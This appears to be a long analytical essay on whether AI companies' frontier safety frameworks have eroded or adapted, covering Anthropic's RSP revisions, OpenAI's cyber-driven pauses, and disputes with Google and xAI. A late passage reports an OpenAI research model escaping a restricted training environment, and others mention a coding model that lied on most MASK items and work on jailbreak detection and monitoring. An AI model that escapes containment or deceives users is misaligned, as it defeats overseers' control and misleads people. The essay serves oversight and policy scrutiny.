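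Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without giving them a new version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as spelling corrections, but two edits to Meta's framework were material. One of them, made in early 2025, narrowed the framework from models that match or exceed the most capable ones available to only those that exceed them. By late March 2025, there were therefore two different texts labelled version 1.1.

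#### Promises that depend on rivals

Like OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic have made their safeguards depend partly on what other companies do. Version 3.0 of DeepMind's policy lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let it lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, but Anthropic promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government for regulation.

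The argument for these clauses is that a company that holds back alone may fall behind its competitors without making anyone much safer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites a warning from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage.

Each company's safeguards become part of the baseline for the others. If one company lowers its safeguards, its rivals are allowed to lower theirs, so safeguards could weaken across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Comparing old and new texts would not reveal this, because the companies would not need to rewrite their commitments again.

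### A standard narrowed days before it applied

Anthropic narrowed a security requirement in May 2025, just before having to meet it. The requirement was part of the ASL-3 standard, which sets the protections for models that might help amateurs build biological or similar weapons. The standard had required Anthropic to protect a model's weights even from its own employees. Version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May, made an exception for employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying the ASL-3 protections.

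Anthropic described the change as minor. It argued that stolen weights were not a large part of the risk from amateurs, and that the dangers of a model able to do a junior researcher's job didn't depend on theft.

Anthropic didn't say at the time how many employees had that access, which determines how much protection the change removed. If most of the technical staff had it, the standard became much weaker. Protection against outsiders would be weaker too, since hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account.

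The timing raises the question of whether Anthropic could have met the original requirement. It may have had temporary measures that met it but were too expensive to maintain. Or it may have decided, once it had a real model to consider, that the requirement was stricter than the risk justified. Outsiders couldn't tell which was true, and they had only about a week to object before the new standard took effect.

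Anthropic published a redline with version 2.2, so this revision would score zero for silent changes. The redline let critics find the new exception and question it within days. But a low rate of silent revisions is not evidence that a company had good reasons for its changes or made them at a good time.

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause training or delay deployment whenever it couldn't meet its own safety standard. The first revision, in October 2024, allowed it to use interim measures instead if they gave the same level of assurance. This change was not among the 11 items in the changelog. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to pause training until version 3.0, when it removed the promise and explained at length why.

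### How strong are the frameworks now?

Zhu measures the direction of change but not how much protection a framework originally offered. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, scores the text of all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Frameworks score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and writing that a company "may consider" a measure earns less than writing that it "will" take it.

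Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that copied the best existing text on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting commitments that competitors have already published.

The criteria are deliberately demanding, and a company may do more in practice than it promises in writing. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, so it doesn't reflect the loss of its promise to pause. Even so, the results suggest that the companies' written commitments were already weak before they began to erode.

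The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their written commitments. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety testing, harm to users and whistleblower protection, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. No company scored above a C+ overall. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The other four companies had not published a framework, and each received a D- or an F.

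The index's main finding on commitments is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own initiative. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The index supports Zhu's finding but is not fully independent of SaferAI's assessment. Its section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on SaferAI's evidence, although the panel decided the grades. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator and relied mostly on public information. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk and several panel members share its concerns.

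A company's overall grade is also a poor measure of how strong any single commitment is. Meta's grade rose from a D to a D+ between the winter 2025 index and this one, even though the reviewers thought its commitment to pause had weakened.

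## When is a loosened commitment erosion, and when is it adaptation?

Loosening a commitment is adaptation if something else now serves the same purpose at least as well. Otherwise it is erosion. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 contains both. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish more about its risks. It also dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the new policy replaces that promise when a close competitor has weak safeguards.

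### Drift or improvement?

Implementation researchers disagree about how freely people should change a proven practice. On the stricter view, a trial shows that a particular protocol works, so any departure from it will probably lose some of the benefit. The English checklist study fits this view, since partly completed checklists brought patients no measurable benefit. Matching Michigan, England's looser copy of the Keystone programme, fits it too.

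David Chambers, Russell Glasgow and Kurt Stange set out the opposing view in 2013 as the Dynamic Sustainability Framework. A trial tests a practice in particular places at a particular time, but staff, patients, equipment and medical knowledge then change, so an unrevised protocol fits less and less well. Chambers and his colleagues argued that hospitals should keep measuring results and adjusting the practice, and that its benefits could then grow over time.

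The two views overlap. Birken and colleagues, who include Chambers, define sustainment as continued use of a practice "as intended", but add that this often involves adapting it. Only four of the 648 studies behind their review cited the Dynamic Sustainability Framework, though many of the 648 are older than the framework. Its central prediction has had little testing.

Both views are compatible with a practical test of whether a change preserves the function of the original step. To apply it, you work out what the step was for, find what does that job now, and ask whether the replacement would work in the situations the step was meant for. By this test, the following two hospital changes are adaptations. When the Auckland hospital tied Sign Out to the first swab count, the team still had to check the same things, and it did so more often. The children's wards in Beirut made far fewer observations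 in the second year, and compliance held steady.

Unlike a hospital, which can check its judgement by counting infections, an AI company can't count the catastrophes it has prevented. Applying the test to a safety framework therefore depends much more on reading the text and on indirect evidence, such as how often testers get past a safeguard.

### What Anthropic promised and what replaced it

Before version 3.0, Anthropic presented its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the policy always included an exception. In the 2023 policy, the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception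 to cover any competitor that went ahead without equivalent safeguards.

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The new policy has three main parts:

- **Industry-wide recommendations.** At each capability threshold, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic will campaign for these standards but doesn't promise to meet them alone.
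- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This is a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic describes them as goals against which it will grade itself, and "not hard commitments".
- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, Anthropic will assess the overall risk from its public models, and from internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

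Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress. If it has such a model and is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can show strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are as good.

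Neither promise applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is the most likely situation, and expects Anthropic would carry on (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

### Would a pause by one company help?

Anthropic mainly argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If it stopped while others continued, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports.

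Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues this at greater length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also doubts that a pause would alarm governments, because a company can lose confidence that a model is safe long before it can convince anyone else that the model is dangerous. For example, Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping amateurs build weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

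Williams and Freund think a pause could be more persuasive than that. A company that gives up revenue sends a credible signal that it takes the danger seriously, and this might prompt governments to act. A company that declares the risk unacceptable in a Risk Report but carries on is unlikely to have the same effect. The promise also meant that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation. But Williams and Freund worry less than some critics about losing the promise, because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause.

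Both sides are predicting what would happen in a situation that hasn't occurred. Anthropic writes that the problem of a responsible developer pausing while others race ahead "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky accepts that a pause by one company might be right in some future circumstances, but he objects to promising one in advance because he doesn't think anyone can yet specify those circumstances well.

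The argument from competition also gives Anthropic a reason to seek regulation that would bind everyone. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has done less to secure it than its own reasoning requires. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that included speed limits on AI development, but he still described a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

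### Honest assessments and achievable goals

Karnofsky also argues that the old promise made honest risk assessment harder. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of its higher thresholds, it might have had to stop work for years. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous ability, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to any.

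This is a plausible danger, and Canadian nurses faced similar pressure to tick incomplete checklists.

However, Anthropic still judges its own work under the new policy and has commercial reasons to find its models safe. Mowshowitz expects the company to keep believing it has a strong argument after he no longer finds it strong. He trusts other developers even less to judge their own arguments. He describes the result as "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models (Mowshowitz).

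Karnofsky also argues that people work harder towards goals they can reach. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak (trick into giving forbidden answers) on biological and chemical weapons, which required many teams with other priorities to co-operate. He says the next set of requirements seemed so far out of reach that people made no comparable effort to meet them.

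The success Karnofsky cites came while the promise to pause was still in force, so it may not carry over to a roadmap without that promise. He thinks most of the pressure came from a public goal that the company's leaders supported, and much less from the threat of a halt. He calls the roadmap's strength "very much an open question".

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always included an exception for competitors. He also accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

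A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding "on more than a dozen occasions". According to Mowshowitz, many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless.

Mowshowitz argues that some people also made important decisions relying on the promise. Commitments are meant partly to let others rely on what a company will do, and they can't do that if the company leaves itself discretion, even if it uses that discretion well. Williams and Freund still prefer an openly abandoned promise to one the company would not have kept. That is a good argument for being honest about the change, but it doesn't make the replacement as protective as the original promise.

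### The function test, change by change

#### The promise to pause

The promise was meant to stop an unsafe model and to pressure the company to build safeguards in time. The roadmap may provide that pressure, but nothing fully replaces the promise to stop, because neither of the remaining promises to delay covers a close race with a careless rival. This is erosion, although the loss is smaller than it first appears because the old promise already had an exception for competitors.

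Anthropic could reply that the commitment's real purpose was to reduce the risk to the world, and that a pause in a close race wouldn't have done so. If so, the company gave up very little protection. But this reply depends on the disputed prediction about rivals, so it can't settle whether the replacement is equivalent.

Anthropic can still choose to pause, which it made explicit in version 3.1, according to its version history. In November 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

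#### Security against governments

Under the old policy, Anthropic expected its more dangerous future models to need much stronger security, at Level 4 on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. That level should protect model weights from theft by state-backed attackers. Level 4 now appears only among the industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic itself plans to maintain its current protections, pursue ambitious security research, and make many smaller improvements.

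Karnofsky thinks the old focus on weights may have drawn effort away from ordinary security work that protects against many kinds of attack, so the new plan could reduce risk more for the same effort. But it still includes no promise to protect against a determined government, so by the function test this commitment has eroded too.

#### The case for safety when AI can do research

The old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 removes both the threshold and the requirement. The remaining threshold is higher and applies to AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

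Risk Reports provide much of the information that the old requirement did, and in some ways improve on it. Anthropic must publish them regularly, whether or not a model has reached a threshold, and they cover some models that the public can't use. After reading the first 104-page report, Mowshowitz agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to carry out catastrophic sabotage. But he thought the best evidence was that the model wasn't capable enough, which would not apply to more capable models.

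The old requirement also obliged Anthropic to show that the risk was acceptable. A Risk Report can conclude that the risk is high, and Anthropic may still proceed if it thinks the benefits are worth it. The change therefore improved disclosure but weakened the limit on what the company can do.

#### Risks that disappeared from the list

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe, but they found no explanation in the policy. If that was the reason, the change could be a sensible adaptation. Without a stated reason or a replacement commitment, outsiders should provisionally count it as erosion.

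By contrast, Anthropic may change the specific measures in its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but it promises to keep them "equally or more robust". It has specified what the safeguards must achieve and allowed the method to change. This is close to what Chambers and colleagues recommend, though Anthropic still has to keep the promise.

### Is Anthropic keeping to its roadmap?

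Anthropic has met most of the roadmap goals that have come due and has been open about changing others. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* had twelve dated updates by 19 October 2026, eight months after the company set the first goals. *Previous goals* keeps the old wording, so anyone can compare those goals with what happened.

| Goal | Original deadline | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; Anthropic later decided against a follow-up goal |
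| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April, with two projects |
| First phase of a model for a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Postponed to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
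| Check that training follows Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Reworded in July, retired in October |
| Match outside testers at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

The jailbreak goal has the clearest result. Anthropic had committed to building a method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty programme. It tested an automated system on eight questions against three generations of its safeguards. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other, taking one or two days where the bounty programme took weeks or months. Anthropic graded the results itself, but it had defined success beforehand.

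The secure research environment is a harder case. In May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months to work on broader security improvements. It also said it had come to doubt that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and listed the controls it would need, but had done little on the physical security in the original idea. Anthropic kept the main goal and may well have been right about its priorities.

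#### The goal that Anthropic retired

The goal most like an eroded commitment concerned Claude's Constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave. In February, the company promised to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July, it "clarified" that the 90 days would start when it deployed a model trained on the new text. This loosens the commitment by allowing a later deadline, but publishing the text before any deployed model follows it may have little value.

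Anthropic had also promised to check a representative sample of its training data against the Constitution. It did so, but stopped checking routinely because the check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It also used deliberately misaligned models to test its arguments for alignment, but less extensively than it had intended.

Dropping a redundant check is adaptation if the other reviews catch the same problems. One later rerun also found nothing, which is some evidence that they do, but all of the evidence comes from Anthropic. A check for rare and serious failures can find nothing for a long time and still be worth keeping. Anthropic retired the goal without setting a new alignment goal, and kept only the promise to update the public Constitution.

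The company promised to try not to make goals easier "because we simply can't execute". It has mostly attributed its changes to better priorities or redundant work, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the real reason was difficulty carrying out the goals. The record also covers only eight months, and hospital compliance often looked good at that stage. Three of the roadmap's larger goals, including comprehensive monitoring of AI development inside the company, aren't due until 2027.

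Anthropic has also strengthened part of the replacement policy. At first, the policy required an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered an extremely capable model and left out important information. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request a review and approve the reviewer.

### How an outsider can judge a change

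Whether a loosened commitment is erosion or adaptation depends mainly on whether the company has named an equivalent safeguard. The replacement has to work in the same circumstances as the original, so a report on risk can't replace a promise to stop. Without an equivalent, the change is erosion even if the company had good reasons for it. When outsiders can't tell whether a replacement is equivalent, they can use three other pieces of evidence to decide how far to trust the company's account.

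One test is whether the company gave its reasons before the change. Ideally, the original commitment specifies what evidence would justify loosening it. Anthropic's exception for competitors partly did this, but the company removed the promise without claiming that the exception applied. Karnofsky had argued for the change inside Anthropic for about a year and had shown drafts to some people privately, so there was probably time for public comment. Under the policy, Anthropic can publish a revision as late as the day it takes effect.

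It also matters how close the old rule was to binding when the company loosened it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025 just before having to meet it. On 10 February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher. It also said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult", and it removed the threshold two weeks later.

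This doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding the rule, since the company had already begun publishing sabotage risk reports without waiting for a model to reach the threshold. Karnofsky also argues that changing the rule at the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal to other companies. But a company has more to gain from loosening a rule that is close to binding, so it should have to provide stronger evidence that the change is safe.

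Finally, outsiders should look at who approved the change and whether those people could have refused. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is better than letting the team that has to meet a requirement rewrite it alone, but the policy doesn't require approval from anyone outside the company's governance. Karnofsky describes revising the policy as already slow and difficult. As a modest improvement, one reader of Mowshowitz's essay suggested that Anthropic publicly commit to a revision procedure that outsiders could see and the company couldn't bypass, and that would be no slower than its usual one.

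## Do companies do what their current policies say?

Sometimes they do, but outsiders can rarely confirm it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on new models for safety reasons, even though this put them at some disadvantage. Critics have accused Google, OpenAI and xAI of releasing models without following their own frameworks. OpenAI and xAI replied that the rules in question didn't apply, and Google replied that it had done enough testing. Nobody outside the companies had both the information and the authority to decide who was right.

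### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

The broadest check on companies' conduct is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025). It scored the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

The eight commitments were too loosely worded to score directly. In one, for example, companies agree to empower their trust and safety teams but don't specify how. So the researchers broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. The commitment on red-teaming became three indicators: whether the company does it internally, whether it uses outside testers, and whether the tests cover the risks the White House listed.

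A company earned a point if the researchers found that one of its published documents showed it doing what the indicator describes. They collected documents up to the end of 2024 and left out leaks, press reports and other people's analyses.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. All six had also signed in the first round, so the scores can't show whether membership, early commitment or company size explains their better results.

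Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. This commitment has three indicators: security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Across the 16 companies, that average is about eight points out of a possible 48. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored any points, while the other eleven, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, scored none. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, according to the International AI Safety Report's 2025 update, which seems to be describing this study.

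A company that scored zero may still protect its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing its defences. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, and Wang and colleagues think the commitment on weights didn't suit them.

The 53% measures how much the companies had documented, and their real compliance could be higher or lower. A company can do the work and leave no public record, so the scores may be too low. They can also be too high, because a point rests on the company's own description of what it does. Surgical checklist records had a similar problem, since they included steps that teams had skipped.

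The version of the commitments that the first seven companies signed covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. Read literally, this wording required nothing of a company slightly behind the leaders. The White House changed it for the companies that signed in September, whose commitments covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The study also can't show whether the commitments changed any company's behaviour. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without them. Detecting erosion would take a second round of scoring with the same indicators, because one set of scores can't show change over time.

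The results of a second round would also be harder to interpret if companies now publish less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose 2023 edition inspired the scoring method, rates how much developers disclose about topics such as training data, computing power and how people use their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Some of the fall may come from changes in the indicators and the companies covered. The index doesn't measure whether companies keep safety promises, but a company that discloses less would score lower on the White House indicators even if its conduct stayed the same.

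### Did Google's new Deep Think need new tests?

Most detailed claims that a company broke its framework come from outside critics. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to and violations of companies' safety policies. The article is openly critical and argues for independent standards, but it includes the companies' replies.

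On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits the company to running new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further safety evaluations, and that the results showed it could safely release the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out the following week, and Google published a separate model card for it. (A model card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests.)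 Gallagher takes this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

Google's first answer, even if accurate, doesn't settle the matter, because the commitment depends on how much performance has increased. A large enough increase would require new tests even if the underlying model hadn't changed.

It is less clear that the jump was large enough to count as a "material" increase. The clause gives no figure for one, and Google decides what counts. The 31.1% came from the standard model, so some of the difference may be due to the Deep Think mode rather than the February changes. A model can also get much better at abstract puzzles without getting better at helping someone make a weapon.

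Google's second answer could mean that it complied, because the clause calls for evaluations and a company can run an evaluation without publishing it. To check, an outsider would need to know which model was running on 12 February, what tests Google had run on it, and whether Google had finished them before the launch.

### What did OpenAI's rules require of GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, the same month. It was the first model OpenAI classified as "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the company's framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

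OpenAI defended itself by saying the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, which means working independently on long tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both read the text and concluded it wasn't ambiguous.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI won't deploy a model at the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and it leaves OpenAI to judge when it has done so. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Critics can argue that OpenAI misread its own rules, but they have nowhere to appeal. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks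 they publish, though Gallagher points out that the law provides no independent check on whether they do.

Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, it makes the safeguard depend on long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no robust way to evaluate. Under that rule, OpenAI can release a model without the safeguard when it doesn't know whether the model has the ability. A more cautious rule would apply the safeguard until tests had ruled the ability out, as OpenAI did with a different model six months later.

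### A numerical limit at xAI

In August 2025, xAI adopted an unusually clear limit that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK benchmark. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a MASK score of 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when the model acts on its own, as coding models increasingly do. The rule, as Gallagher reports it, made no exception for coding. If xAI wanted to argue that a test of honesty in conversation reveals little about a coding tool, it should have written that exception into the rule before releasing the model.

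Because the limit was a number, this dispute was much narrower than the other two. Both sides accepted the score and disagreed only about whether the rule covered the model. A precise limit can also encourage a company to aim just below it. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, which Gallagher describes as just below the threshold. That score complies with the rule, but a model that close to the limit could easily exceed it in a repeat test.

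### OpenAI slows down for Astra

The strongest evidence that a framework can affect conduct comes from OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI tightened its controls even though it had not found that Astra had reached the threshold.

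A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's earlier models had reached at most the High threshold, which restricts deployment. At Critical, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model.

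OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

OpenAI disclosed the better-known pause eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well.) Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

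The framework was only part of the reason for this pause. In July, one of OpenAI's security tests had turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI cited the attack, the evidence about Astra and the speed of its own research. It also said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, so it probably did more than the framework required.

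OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it's a false alarm, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

These costs make it less likely that the announcement was only for show, but OpenAI itself reported them. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes doubts among internet users. Some asked what evidence outsiders would see that OpenAI had finished strengthening its security. Others suspected that AI companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

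OpenAI had commercial reasons not to pause. Liu reports that its revenue grew by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but that its operating loss widened to $12.3 billion and investors complained that it was falling behind Anthropic. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. If he is right, the pause would hurt OpenAI's business, but mostly later.

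A pause also doesn't show that the safeguards work afterwards. OpenAI's August changes included stricter controls on internet access from its research systems. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of internet address look-ups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training again, which suggests that it took the problem seriously, but the escape shows that its stricter controls still had gaps.

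### Anthropic delays a model it hadn't promised to delay

Anthropic's pause in November 2026 is harder to count as compliance, because Dario Amodei presented it as voluntary. The company held back the general release of new advanced models and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and moved the start of pretraining from November to January to meet it.

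Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was transferring more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company said it could delay the release further if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

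Amodei also proposed that all developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic adopted a much weaker version and will try waiting 14 days.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but they evidently didn't treat the delay as a serious loss. If investors reward visible caution, companies will have less reason to abandon it but more reason to exaggerate how cautious they are.

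One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was using the gap for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought someone inside the company would expose a fake pause. The staff transfers make the first explanation less likely, but outsiders can't check the transfers either.

If the delay is as Amodei describes it, Anthropic did more than its policy clearly required, and it was still willing to slow down after February, when it removed its promise to pause. But outsiders can't hold the company to a voluntary delay, because Anthropic chose the standard and the length of the delay, and will decide when it has met the standard.

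### How fast is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research concerns AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Almost all the evidence about whether Anthropic has reached it is Anthropic's own, so the threshold tests whether a company will report reaching one when outsiders have little evidence. Reaching it wouldn't automatically oblige Anthropic to stop.

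Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. An outside review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

The next Risk Report came out in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. The report also said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

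*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two times. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR checked the numbers in the private version and found that one important measure implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

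#### What METR found

METR looked well beyond the Risk Report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

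METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of what models can do. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth before then.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 (Bot Mutiny) | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, across other ways of analysing it (Bot Mutiny) | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
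| With models from all developers included (Bot Mutiny) | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement (Bot Mutiny) | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If overall progress has doubled, a simple calculation suggests that AI alone would account for a speedup of about 1.8 times. Anthropic's "not yet" is therefore defensible if the question is how much AI itself speeds up research. The answer also depends on the baseline, which is the average for 2018 to 2024 in Anthropic's policy and March 2024 to October 2025 in METR's comparison.

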